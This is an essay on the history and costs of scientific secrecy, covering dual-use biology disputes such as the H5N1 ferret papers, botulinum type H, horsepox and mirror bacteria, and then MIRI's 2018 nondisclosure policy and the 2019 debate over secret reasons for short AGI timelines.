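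Fission is a closer match than cryptography to the silence of AI safety researchers, because Szilard feared the bomb itself and physicists organised the silence before the state took over. But in 1940 only a handful of nuclear physics laboratories mattered, and Breit needed only a few journal editors to cooperate. AI researchers can put papers online without an editor's approval, so a similar pact would need far more people to keep to it.

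These cases are also a biased sample, because historians can study only the secrets that somebody has rediscovered or released. Governments release the ones that no longer seem to matter. GCHQ could disclose its work in 1997 because the method had been in print for twenty years. Other secrets from the same period may have misled the public more and still be hidden, so gaps of five, sixteen or twenty-seven years are a poor guide to the usual length.

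The largest difference from AI is how exactly people could check the answers. Physicists can measure how many neutrons carbon absorbs. Anyone who doubts Coppersmith can count the entries in the S-boxes, and anyone can see whether the 1998 machine finds the key. A private argument that some way of building AI will stall has no such test. If a researcher wrote one down in 2020 and released it in 2035, readers would learn what the researcher had believed, but by then developers would have changed the method many times. If the method had succeeded, the researcher could say that one of the changes had supplied the missing piece, and people could still argue about whether the original objection had been correct.

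## Biosecurity from 2001: withheld methods, withheld sequences and public warnings

Biologists adopted secrecy later than physicists and cryptographers, and did so one paper at a time. In January 2001 a team in Canberra reported that, while trying to develop a contraceptive to control wild mice, it had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed many vaccinated mice. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox, so the result raised concerns about human vaccines. The team published in full, and one member, Ron Jackson, said they wanted to warn people that this was possible.

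In October 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to several public figures in the United States. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* describes what followed. Congress asked for advice on "dual-use" research, meaning legitimate work that someone could use to cause harm. A panel listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved scrutiny. In 2005 the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which could only make recommendations and whose members came from biology, medicine, law and national security.

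The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity at first favored publication. In 2005 it reviewed two papers on reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus and advised the journals to print them in full. Earlier that year, US government officials had urged Bruce Alberts, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, to keep a paper about a possible terrorist attack on the milk supply out of the academy's journal. The board had not yet met, so the decision was left to Alberts, and the journal published the paper.

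### What people believed about the ferrets

H5N1 is a bird flu that has destroyed poultry flocks across Asia. It rarely passes from person to person, so doctors had confirmed only about 600 human cases by early 2012, but nearly 60% of those patients had died. Nobody knew whether the virus could evolve to spread through the air between mammals. Two teams with American funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, found that altered versions could spread this way between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

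Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. In *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1*, Cohen (2012) quotes him calling it "very bad news, indeed" and saying that the virus spread as efficiently as seasonal flu. In November he told *Science* that it was probably among the most dangerous viruses anyone could make.

The board's members had received both manuscripts in October, with instructions to destroy them after review. After more than five weeks of argument, they voted unanimously to recommend that the journals publish the conclusions but that only approved scientists and health officials see the methods and data. The board had never recommended such a restriction before.

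So for months the public argued about two papers that almost nobody had read. *The New York Times* wrote of a "doomsday" virus, and ABC News reported in February 2012 that airborne infection had killed all 40 exposed animals. Specialists were mistaken too. *With new data, NSABB may revisit H5N1 studies* (2012), from the news service of CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre in Minnesota, reports Anthony Fauci's account of a closed meeting of flu experts in Geneva that February. Fauci, whose institute had funded the work, said that most of them had thought the virus spread easily when ferrets sneezed and killed every ferret it infected.

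On 29 February Fouchier showed some of his data in public. Four infected ferrets had passed the virus to three of the four ferrets in a neighbouring cage, and in a follow-up it spread to both of the ferrets exposed. But the animals shed much less virus than ferrets with pandemic flu, and often began shedding it days later. Of eight ferrets that received the virus through the nose, one became severely ill and none died. The virus was lethal when the researchers put very high doses into the lungs. No ferret that caught it through the air had become severely ill.

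The alarm began with Fouchier's own account in Malta, not with redaction, but redaction kept the mistake going. Fouchier did not answer when *Science* asked him about the discrepancy. Fauci said the clarification was overwhelmingly a matter of understanding the old data, so a few dozen people already had much of the information that would have corrected the public. Kawaoka had told readers of *Nature* in January that his own virus killed no ferrets. He could say so without revealing anything about how he had made it, and Fouchier could have done the same months earlier.

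The correction also went further than the evidence. Fouchier argued that an H5N1 virus that spread among people would probably cause mostly mild disease, since people have some immunity from ordinary flu. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, replied that nothing beyond the animal experiments supported this and that plenty of experience with patients contradicted it. Ferrets that caught the altered virus through the air survived, but this did not settle whether it was less virulent than the wild virus, which had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. David Relman, a microbiologist on the board, saw no convincing evidence that the altered virus was any less virulent.

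### The second vote

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012, read revised manuscripts, and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that the papers would not let anyone cause harm soon, because the viruses described did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They thought health officials might use the results to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States appeared to be hoarding the results. The minority thought somebody with bad intentions could use Fouchier's paper immediately. They doubted that surveillance was good enough to benefit from the results, and worried that health officials would focus on the laboratory's mutations while wild viruses changed in other ways.

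By the time of the vote, the board could no longer choose selective sharing, the option it had first recommended, so the result does not clearly show support for openness. The director of the National Institutes of Health told members that export controls and freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective sharing quickly, which left them to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, said that even the twelve who voted to publish were uneasy, and he and several others still preferred controlled access. Alberts, by then the editor of *Science*, had been surprised to learn, after the board recommended such a system, that nobody had one ready. Researchers have since used managed access for findings about AI protein design.

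The government accepted the advice in April, and the papers appeared in May and June. In his paper, Fouchier confirmed that the virus had spread between ferrets through the air and that none of the animals infected that way had died. Any virologist could now check claims that had been in the news for nine months. The record still has a deliberate gap, because the board asked that Fouchier's paper leave out anything that would help someone make a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne.

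### The toxin that other laboratories could not test

Botulinum toxin, which causes paralysis, is the most poisonous substance known. Until 2013 scientists knew of seven types, labelled A to G, and the US government stockpiled antitoxins against all of them. Then Stephen Arnon's group at the California Department of Public Health examined bacteria from a sick baby and found a toxin that none of the available antitoxins neutralized in mouse tests. They called it type H, the first new type in over forty years.

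They published two papers on the new botulinum toxin that October, but left out the gene sequence so that nobody could make the toxin before an antitoxin existed. They planned to release the sequence once there was one. CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* reported that David Hooper, an editor of the journal, saw no drawback to the secrecy except the delay in releasing the sequence.

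Eric Johnson, who had studied botulinum toxin in Wisconsin for thirty years, wrote to the journal that the experiments did not prove the toxin was a new type, and that nobody could evaluate the claim without access to the materials. Andreas Rummel, a toxin researcher in Hannover, suspected it was a hybrid of known types. He asked for even part of the sequence, which would have helped hospitals diagnose patients. According to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014), Arnon told him to search the web for Iran and botulinum toxin.

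Arnon had also kept the bacteria from the government's specialists. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for the strain in 2011 so that it could test the stockpiled antitoxins. In September 2012 an official at the National Institutes of Health threatened to "declare defeat" over what might be a serious gap in the country's defences. The CDC received the strain in January 2014.

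Before the end of that year its scientists had found that the antitoxin in the stockpile worked, as NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported. Robert Tauxe of the CDC compared the toxin to the scissors on a Swiss Army knife. One part cuts a protein inside the nerve cell, and the immune system recognizes the larger handle. In the new toxin the cutting part resembled type F, but the handle resembled type A, so type A antitoxin stopped it, as Rummel had guessed. The full study, with tests in mice and in nerve cells, appeared in June 2015.

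Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, told CIDRAP that the Californians had used an older military antitoxin, and that the first tests may have failed because it had lost potency. She called this a guess. If she was right, a second laboratory with a fresher supply could have found the error in its first round of experiments.

Arnon's group withheld the sequence because it believed no antitoxin worked, but nobody else could check this while the group withheld both the sequence and the bacteria. For about fourteen months, the public believed that an untreatable poison had turned up in California. If the CDC had received the strain when it first asked, the mistake might never have been published.

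The refusal to share the strain caused more of this damage than the redacted article did. Keim approved of the redaction as a good way to publish the warning without the sequence. But he argued that Arnon's group could have sent the sequence to other laboratories under a confidentiality agreement, and that other scientists should have received the bacteria sooner. Those scientists had to sequence the genome again. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published the sequence in December 2014, after learning from the CDC that the antitoxin worked.

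Arnon's caution was reasonable if the toxin really was untreatable, but keeping it from the CDC was unreasonable either way. The delay prolonged a false alarm if existing antitoxins worked, and otherwise it kept the people best placed to develop a treatment from working on one.

The public record of the case contained a second error, about who had decided to withhold the sequence. An editorial in the journal said that a government committee had reviewed and approved the papers, and that the authors had received approval to publish without the sequence. Korch (2014) replied for the US health department in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* that officials had never seen the manuscripts, had no power to approve them and had not recommended withholding anything. California's health department also had to retract its statement to reporters that federal agencies were behind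 the decision. For half a year, anyone who studied this case to learn how the government handles dangerous findings would have read about a policy that did not exist.

### Horsepox

Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, hold the only known stocks of the virus. In 2016 David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, told a World Health Organization committee that his team had synthesized horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus. Journalists reported this widely in July 2017. Two journals declined the paper, and *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018 after its own dual-use committee found that the benefits outweighed the risks. Each journal decided separately, so the most permissive one determined whether the paper was published, as the unilateralist's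 curse would predict.

Evans argued that experts had known for years that such a synthesis was possible in principle, and that governments would not take this seriously until somebody did it. Critics, including the biosecurity specialists Tom Inglesby and Gregory Koblentz, objected that the work brought the re-creation of smallpox closer. They also thought it had little benefit, since the vaccine the team hoped to develop would compete with safe ones already available.

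Evans makes a good argument for announcing the result. Governments needed to know that securing the remaining virus stocks no longer guaranteed that smallpox was gone for good, and they knew this six months before the paper appeared. Publishing the methods added little to the public's understanding of the danger and mostly helped people who wanted to make a virus. It did let other virologists check the claim, and type H shows that an announcement without supporting details can be wrong. But a few vetted laboratories could have checked the claim in private.

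### Counting the scientists who hold back

Each of these disputes became public because someone had written a paper. When the type H papers appeared, Relman said he knew of no definite earlier case in which life scientists had voluntarily withheld a finding for security reasons, but he imagined it had happened "not infrequently". Surveying scientists is the obvious way to find out how often it has happened.

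The largest attempt to measure voluntary restraint among life scientists is the National Research Council's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009), a joint project with the American Association for the Advancement of Science. In 2007 the association emailed a questionnaire to 10,000 of its members in the life sciences, and 1,570 completed it. Counting some who didn't finish, 1,744 answered the question about changes to their work, and 260 of them, or 15%, said they had made changes because they feared misuse, though no rule required it. Some had dropped projects, ended collaborations or withheld results.

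That 15% is uncertain, and the committee warned against generalizing from it. People who work with dangerous microbes were probably more likely to answer, and if nobody who ignored the email had changed anything, the share among all 10,000 would be under 3%. The timing of the changes is more informative. Many respondents had acted while designing a study, choosing collaborators or first discussing the work, before there was a manuscript to redact. The committee had expected fewer changes, based on known cases of altered or unpublished papers. Some of the caution may have been excessive, and the National Research Council gave the example of excluding foreigners from laboratories.

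*Forbidden Knowledge* (Kempner, Merz and Bosk, 2011) draws on interviews in which the sociologist Joanna Kempner asked 41 academic researchers in 2002 and 2003 about what they avoid. Twenty-eight agreed that scientists should seek and report the truth whatever its ethical or social implications, and 23 agreed that society may limit what they study, so at least ten agreed with both. CBS News, reporting earlier results from the same interviews, said that half felt constrained by formal rules and even more by unspoken ones. Researchers learn the unspoken rules largely from stories about colleagues who got into trouble.

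Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, studied scientists whose government grants critics had attacked as a waste of money during a political controversy, although none of them lost funding. She interviewed 30 of them and surveyed 82. About half now left potentially controversial words out of their grant applications, and a quarter had dropped whole topics. The field's grant titles would therefore give a false picture of what these scientists were studying.

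Silence would bias the record if it depended on what a person believes, but none of these surveys shows whether it does. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to measuring this. The researchers invited 4,603 professors to an anonymous survey, and 470 answered at least part of it. For each of ten contested claims, mostly about sex, race and politics, the professors rated how likely it was to be true and how reluctant they would be to share their view in a professional setting.

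For nine of the ten claims, people who believed the claim were more reluctant to speak, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.50. A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship, and 1 a perfect one. For the tenth, the doubters were more reluctant. An outsider who listened only to public discussion would therefore overestimate how many psychologists reject the nine claims. This is the same imbalance in who speaks as in the example of the hypothetical hundred researchers, here found in a real profession, but the evidence has two weaknesses. Professors who reported some reluctance on a sliding scale may still have spoken, and nine in ten of those invited did not reply, perhaps including the most cautious.

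Psychologists mostly feared their colleagues and social media. Tenured and untenured professors were equally reluctant, averaging about 40 on a 100-point scale. Someone who keeps quiet to protect the world may behave quite differently, so we can't assume these correlations would be the same size in AI.

Clark, Jussim and colleagues argue in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (2023) that the wish to protect others is a common reason for suppressing research. Their review, which has 39 authors, cites a national survey of American faculty in which 25% said they were very or extremely likely to censor themselves in academic publications, and 91% were at least somewhat likely to do so in some professional setting or on social media. They accept that scientists may have good reason to weigh harm before publishing work that raises the risk of pandemics or nuclear war.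 Their main complaint is that hardly anyone checks whether the predicted harms occur. Some evidence suggests that people overestimate such harms, and Clark and colleagues propose forecasting contests to test this. In Undark's *The Threat of Self-Censorship in Science* (2023), Cory Clark said that self-censorship out of concern for others could be laudable, but that nobody knows how accurate the concern is.

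### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024 a group of specialists chose to warn publicly about mirror bacteria, a danger few people had considered, rather than keep quiet. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody can make one yet, but a few laboratories regarded doing so as an attractive long-term goal. Chemists already study individual mirror molecules as possible drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly.

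Writing in *Science*, 38 researchers warned that immune systems might fail to recognize a mirror bacterium, and that the viruses and predators that control ordinary bacteria might not attack it. They warned that it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread without limit. They thought such an organism was at least a decade away and urged that nobody create one unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. They also published a technical report of about 300 pages on the feasibility and risks with the article. Some of the researchers had worked towards mirror cells, and one of them, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, gave up that goal.

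The warning started a public argument. In February 2025, participants at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering said nobody should make mirror organisms. Further meetings in Paris and Manchester that year discussed the harder question of where research should stop, since some steps towards a mirror cell are also useful for making drugs. Chemists who work on mirror molecules worried that restrictions would reach harmless research.

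If the 38 had kept quiet, the public record on mirror cells would have consisted mostly of papers and grant proposals by people who wanted to make them. A funding agency that read all of it would have seen an exciting project and wrongly concluded that it had no serious opponents. Their warning risked giving somebody the idea of using mirror cells to do harm, but the technical obstacles were large, and the laboratories closest to overcoming them had no wish to cause a catastrophe.

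Nobody can yet say whether the warning about mirror bacteria is right. The CDC could settle the question about type H with a sample of the bacteria and some mice, but testing this warning directly would require making a mirror bacterium.

### How far biology resembles AI

A private belief that an AI idea is dangerous can be wrong in the same way as the belief about type H. A researcher who withholds a capabilities idea because it seems dangerous also withholds it from most of the people who could show that it doesn't work, so the researcher and a few friends may fear a useless idea for years. Checking such a belief is harder in AI, though. The CDC could test a toxin without wanting to use it, whereas a serious test of an idea for a more capable AI may need a great deal of computing power, and the companies that have it would want to use the idea if it worked.

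As in the ferret dispute, when researchers announce that they know something alarming and then decline to explain, other people will fill in the details, usually with something worse or more definite. Kawaoka's short statement about his ferrets suggests a partial remedy, which is to publish whatever limits the claim while withholding the rest. The survey results on timing probably apply to AI research too. If AI researchers also drop a dangerous line of work before writing anything, counting redacted or delayed papers will miss most of what they hold back.

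Biologists can usually separate a warning from the instructions for causing harm. "Horsepox can be synthesized" and "this toxin resists the antitoxin" are useful to a health ministry but give a would-be attacker little practical help. It is much harder to separate the warning from the method in a capability critique, as it was with IBM's reasons for its tables.

The audiences differ too. The mirror-life warning was written for scientists who did not want to release a plague and could change course once they understood the risk. An AI company that reads why its systems fall short will try to fix them, because it set out to build more capable systems. The mirror-life warning is therefore a good precedent for publishing reasons to fear AI, but a much weaker one for publishing what present systems lack.

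## MIRI closes its research and a dispute begins over secret reasons, 2018 to 2019

Until 2018, some of the people most worried about AGI were also the most willing to talk about it. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. They wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, and Yudkowsky assumed then that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He later decided this was wrong, and by about 2003 MIRI was working on *alignment*, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. For years its staff argued openly about how an AI that could improve itself might behave, and published their mathematics.

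On 22 November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results private. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), it was the first prominent organisation in the field to no longer publish all its findings.

### What MIRI stopped publishing, and why

MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2018), announced that most results would stay inside the institute unless somebody decided to release one, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. He outlined the new research but said MIRI would not share the technical details any time soon. Most AI systems learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers little by little to reduce its errors. MIRI wanted a replacement that would be as widely useful but much easier to understand and steer. Soares did not expect it to beat existing methods on speed or cost.

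Several of Soares's reasons had little to do with danger. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining things to outsiders takes time. Its ideas were also half-formed. Soares compared them to Michael Faraday's understanding of electricity and magnetism, which filled hundreds of pages of notes until James Clerk Maxwell compressed it into a few equations. Most scientists could reasonably wait until the ideas had been condensed in this way. Soares also thought that researchers concentrate better when they aren't imagining how their work will look to other people. Counting everything MIRI left unpublished as a dangerous idea would therefore give far too high a total.

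He explained the danger with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic uses a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. Given a value between 3.9 and 4.1, it puts the square root between about 1.97 and 2.03. This shows the user how large the error could be but doesn't make the calculation faster. Discovering this new way of doing arithmetic would have carried no risk of speeding up AI. Probability theory is different because researchers relied on it heavily to invent programs that recognise pictures of cats, even though the theory can't recognise a cat by itself and an engineer can build such a program without thinking much about probability.

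Soares wanted to spread MIRI's insights as widely as possible if they resembled interval arithmetic, but he was much less sure about doing so if they resembled probability theory. He thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind an insight was, and concluded that MIRI should be prepared for potentially very long delays.

This argument could justify keeping almost any deep idea secret, since any of them might one day turn out like probability theory. MIRI had also been overcautious before. Anna Salamon, a member of its board, recalled that the staff had "tried paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, was safe to release. The method involved no practical engineering, and two years after MIRI published it in 2016, Soares said that machine-learning researchers were not using it.

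The case for secrecy also depended on timelines, and was strongest if AGI was far away. Soares pointed out that spillover matters less if AGI is close, because developers who have almost built it have no time to absorb a new theory. He reported significant disagreement inside MIRI about when AGI would come, and did not want a policy that was safe only if it came soon.

His most unusual reason was that secrecy could help researchers think more freely. MIRI's researchers knew that an insight about alignment might also help someone build a more capable system. Many of them, Soares included, had noticed themselves shying away from thoughts whose consequences they had not yet checked. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where people understood that ideas would leave the room only after a tedious process and with everyone's support. They already favoured the arrangement, and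 nobody compared their output with that of an open retreat. But their account fits the biologists who changed their studies before they had a manuscript to redact. One researcher whom MIRI funded described publishing nearly everything, but not pursuing work that seemed likely to increase the risk.

If Soares was right, a closed policy can reduce the share of ideas that reach the public without reducing the number that do, because it leads researchers to some ideas that no one would otherwise have had. But requiring everyone's support to publish gives each participant a veto, which makes a group likely to withhold too much.

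### The costs MIRI counted

Soares listed five drawbacks of the policy. MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers. Researchers elsewhere would lose useful insights, and MIRI would get less feedback from them. Donors would see less of the work they were paying for. Keeping secrets would itself take effort and cause social friction. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial and thought MIRI would bear most of them in full. Elsewhere in the post he added that the longer MIRI waited to release something, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely they would be to waste effort finding it themselves.

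None of the five is about what outsiders would come to believe about AI progress. He came closest when he mentioned that he kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood its motives. He took this as a sign that they had gained little from the papers, so MIRI would lose little by no longer publishing them. He also said that MIRI was not trying to influence the wider field, since other people were already doing that.

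MIRI was withholding alignment research, not forecasts or critiques of other people's methods, so the direct effect on anyone's AI timeline was probably small. But legislators and forecasters who wanted to know how the most worried researchers saw the technology lost a source. MIRI did not list this loss among the drawbacks of its decision, which is an understandable omission for a nonprofit deciding how to use its time.

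*On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) announced the policy on the discussion site LessWrong, and readers immediately raised other drawbacks in the comments. A student planning a dissertation on related problems expected to duplicate MIRI's work. Another reader worried about people who might join the field in five years and were learning it from MIRI's papers. David Manheim reported the same difficulty in biosecurity, where discussing how to prevent a threat can draw attention to it. Somebody asked how to choose between MIRI's view of disclosure and that of Paul Christiano, an OpenAI researcher who later set out a case for sharing.

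OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, was also moving toward publishing less. In its 2018 Charter, it wrote that it expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future." Its policy director, Jack Clark, told Axios that MIRI's step would be useful if only because it would generate data about its consequences. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could fluently continue a piece of text. It feared that people would use the program to produce fake news and spam, so it at first released only a small version, followed by larger ones in stages and the full model that November. OpenAI described its method in a paper, so the staged release did little to hide how to build something better.

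### "The AI Timelines Scam"

In July 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, published an essay called "The AI Timelines Scam". She attacked an argument made by an AI organisation she did not name. The organisation said that AGI was probably near, but that many of the reasons for thinking so had to stay secret because they would help people build it sooner. A colleague had told Taylor that this was a really good lie because nobody could disprove it.

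Most of the essay is about incentives. Taylor argued that people who promise results soon get more money. In 2009 the founder of what became the Human Brain Project predicted a simulated human brain within ten years, and the European Union put 1.3 billion euros into the project, but no such brain appeared. Fear of rivals also brings in money. The US Air Force won funding for missiles in the 1950s by overstating the Soviet arsenal, and in the 1980s Americans argued for more AI research by pointing to an expensive Japanese programme that later failed. Taylor thought the claim that "others will build it first" served the same purpose in AI, and that researchers treated critics such as Gary Marcus, a psychologist who doubted that deep learning was enough, as a nuisance.

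Incentives of this kind exist, but others favour long timelines. Commenters noted that the leading researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Rodney Brooks had all publicly said that AGI was far off. Long timelines were the respectable view, and many in the field feared that funding would collapse if the excitement ended. The example of Marcus was also weaker than it looked. Taylor had quoted criticism of Marcus by Zachary Lipton, a professor, who replied that the quotation lacked context and that he was considerably more sceptical than Marcus about AGI arriving soon.

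Her complaint about secret reasons doesn't depend on the incentives. Anyone can claim to have private reasons, so the listener has to judge the claim by what is known about the speaker. That justifies giving the claim little weight but not calling it a scam, since IBM's secret reasons for its cipher tables turned out to be genuine.

In his post the previous November, Soares had said that many people at MIRI thought short timelines were at least plausible. He had not offered secret evidence for them or made the claim Taylor attacked.

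### A reply from inside MIRI

A MIRI employee who helped run LessWrong replied under the name Vaniver, stressing that the views were personal. He asked whether the essay was meant to describe MIRI, which he thought would be unfair. He then defended keeping reasons secret. If he expected AGI soon because technology X and technology Y might fit together neatly, he argued, saying so could prompt someone to try it and bring AGI sooner. He thought physicists had been sensible to keep quiet about whether a nuclear weapon was possible, even though open debate would have helped answer that technical question.

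He admitted that this had a drawback. Other people might already have found that combining X and Y doesn't work, and he would never hear about it. He thought private discussion would catch some of these mistakes. The case of the botulinum toxin that nobody outside one laboratory could test suggests that private discussion may not catch them quickly, particularly if everyone involved shares the same worry.

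The nuclear comparison does not fully support Vaniver's argument. It is a good reason to conceal X and Y, but a much weaker reason to conceal how likely he thinks AGI is by a given year, because a builder could learn almost nothing from that estimate about what to build.

Vaniver also warned that a partial explanation can mislead. If he has five reasons for wanting privacy and can safely state only three, readers may think those are all he has and judge his case weak. He could avoid that by saying that there are two more. When someone asked why the reasons for privacy should themselves be private, he gave the example of a student who hopes to advise governments one day and can't say "I am hiding my views on X" without revealing that there is something to hide. This is true, but the student is protecting a career. If that is an acceptable reason for secrecy, readers can no longer assume that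 a silent researcher is protecting the world.

Taylor had said that she would have written a different essay, or none, if the technical arguments for AGI arriving soon had convinced her. Another comment illustrated the implication with an example. Suppose Alice avoids discussing biological weapons in public for fear of giving terrorists ideas. Someone who thinks she exaggerates the danger writes that such weapons are very hard to use and that countermeasures waste money. Alice may know exactly why this is wrong, but she does not correct it because her explanation would amount to a set of instructions.

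Readers of the public record normally treat an unanswered argument as a strong one. But if the only people who could answer it think the answer is dangerous, even a bad argument will go unanswered. In 2019 this would have left doubts about AGI arriving soon unchallenged, making public timelines too long. The Alice example does not show that anyone at MIRI was in her position, though, and a critic can't tell whether someone is silent out of tact or lack of interest.

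Sometimes people keep quiet because explaining is too much work. A researcher who summarised Taylor's essay for a newsletter agreed that the field had an incentive to predict AGI soon, but admitted doing what she had criticised by giving short timelines a significant probability without explaining why. His reasons were complicated, and he did not think he could convey them in a few words.

### Publishing the estimate without the reasons

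The most useful proposal came from a commenter replying to Vaniver. The commenter accepted that explaining how particular ideas fit together could be harmful, but said researchers could still publish the probability they give to AGI arriving in each period. They could also say what percentage of their reasoning rests on technical views that must stay private, and publish the rest, such as arguments from how long comparable technologies took to develop.

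The commenter listed four drawbacks of keeping all of this private. Without criticism of their reasoning, safety researchers would be more likely to be wrong and so to work on the wrong things. They would waste effort rederiving one another's arguments and working out whom to trust. People would find it harder to coordinate, because coordination requires facts that everyone knows everyone else knows. And outsiders, including other AI researchers, would take the field less seriously. This last point goes further than Soares's list, which mentions outsiders' money and feedback but not their opinion of whether the worry is justified.

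He then argued, and Vaniver largely agreed, that predictions about technology are usually wrong, so a private theory of how AGI will arrive is probably wrong too, and publishing it would give builders little help. On this view, the more researchers doubt their ideas, the less harm they should expect from sharing them. He saw no reason to think safety researchers were better than other thoughtful researchers at predicting the route to AGI. He also pointed out that someone could have made the same case for secrecy twenty years earlier about self-improving AI, the idea on which MIRI built its reputation, and that publishing that idea had clearly been right.

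The point about doubt holds for the typical idea, but the harm from acceleration depends on the few ideas that work. If one in fifty would bring AGI several years closer, the average harm of publishing may still be large. The historical example isn't decisive either, because MIRI's early arguments were mostly about what to fear, while X and Y would give people things to try.

These objections don't apply to publishing the estimate, because it reveals neither X nor Y. But a percentage of private reasoning is hard to use. Giving two estimates, one with the private reasons and one without, would help more. Suppose a researcher would put the chance of AGI by a certain date at 20% based on public reasons alone, and at 50% with the private reasons included. A reader who thinks there is a one in four chance that the private reasons are sound, and would otherwise trust the public ones, can settle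 on 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 20% = 27.5%.

This can mislead readers when several people do it. Moving from 20% to 50% changes the odds from 1:4 to 1:1, so the private reasons multiply the odds by four. Suppose five researchers publish the same pair of estimates because they all heard the same secret from the same friend. A reader who fully trusts them and thinks they reached their views separately will start at 1:4, multiply by four five times, and arrive at 256:1, or more than 99%, although the secret supports only 50%. In a small field, private reasons would often come from the same source, so researchers would also need to say whether theirs did.

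If a respected researcher suddenly shortens their timeline by ten years, even without giving reasons, competitors learn that something has happened, but not what. Flyorov learned about as much from the missing papers on fission.

An estimate would also have cleared up a confusion that Vaniver described. People can spend all their time preparing for AGI within ten years while thinking it will probably take longer, just as someone with a 5% chance of having Lyme disease may sensibly act on it at once because treatment works best early. Others hear that these people "have short timelines" and assume they think AGI within ten years is the most likely outcome.

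### Alice, Bob and Carol

Taylor replied that technical details might need to be secret but strategy should not be. Taylor argued that either the public should have better beliefs about AI strategy, so people should discuss it openly, or somebody thinks the public should have worse ones, which gives the public reason to distrust that person. Taylor added that people do foolish things because they misunderstand the situation, and that countries even spy on one another partly to avoid arms races caused by ignorance.

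A reader with no connection to MIRI objected that this presumption in favour of openness would apply to almost any subject, and that specific evidence could outweigh it. Suppose an AI researcher, again called Alice, has such evidence but cannot explain it without revealing the dangerous idea. She then cannot justify her secrecy, and if people assume the worst, they punish her for being honest and well informed. She may also start avoiding ideas she would have to keep secret, which is the inhibition MIRI adopted its policy to remove.

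Taylor thought Alice had ways to make her case to the sceptical Bob. Alice could argue from historical or hypothetical cases, or she could tell Carol, whom they both trusted, and Carol could tell Bob how dangerous the information was. If Alice refused to do any of this, Taylor thought it was possible but highly unlikely that Alice was right, and that it was fair for her reputation to suffer. As an alternative explanation, Taylor suspected the appeal of belonging to an inner circle more than selfishness.

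Someone asked who these trusted people were, since many people known for good judgement owe that reputation to private impressions that an outsider doesn't share. Taylor agreed that nobody is trusted by everyone, but she thought it was enough to find one person whom both sides of a particular disagreement trust.

That could work between two researchers, but is much harder with the public. The Senate committee that investigated the Data Encryption Standard played Carol's part, and although its report was correct, people still suspected a trapdoor. Carol also has to be competent to judge the idea. In AI, the people most able to do so often work for companies that would like to use it, and each additional Carol might reveal it.

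The objection about punishing honest people is correct, but Bob can't solve the problem by believing every Alice, because that rewards anyone who pretends to have a secret. The sensible response is to reduce the penalty for honesty, and publishing two estimates does that. Alice can put a figure on record that people can later check against events, so over ten or twenty years she can earn the trust she is asking for.

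One participant gave the Space Shuttle as an example of the damage that unexplained behaviour can do. The United States justified the shuttle by saying it would save money, which was obviously untrue. The Soviet Union assumed that the Americans were acting rationally and must have a secret use for it, so it built a shuttle of its own. The participant offered this as a warning that a strategy can reveal the technical facts behind it, since if there had been a secret use, the Soviets might have found it by looking for one. There was no secret use, and the Soviet Union spent a great deal of money because it drew a false conclusion from a gap in the American explanation.

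### How the 2019 positions look now

Six years after the dispute, one of its participants admitted to having been "way too bearish" about the practical and economic impact of AI. Whatever their motives, the boosters of 2019 had been right that people underrated that impact, even if "AGI" was perhaps the wrong word. As a sign of how far the distortion had spread, Taylor had cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years, a period that ends in 2029. About five years later, another reader remarked that the people Taylor thought were deluding themselves now looked very accurate.

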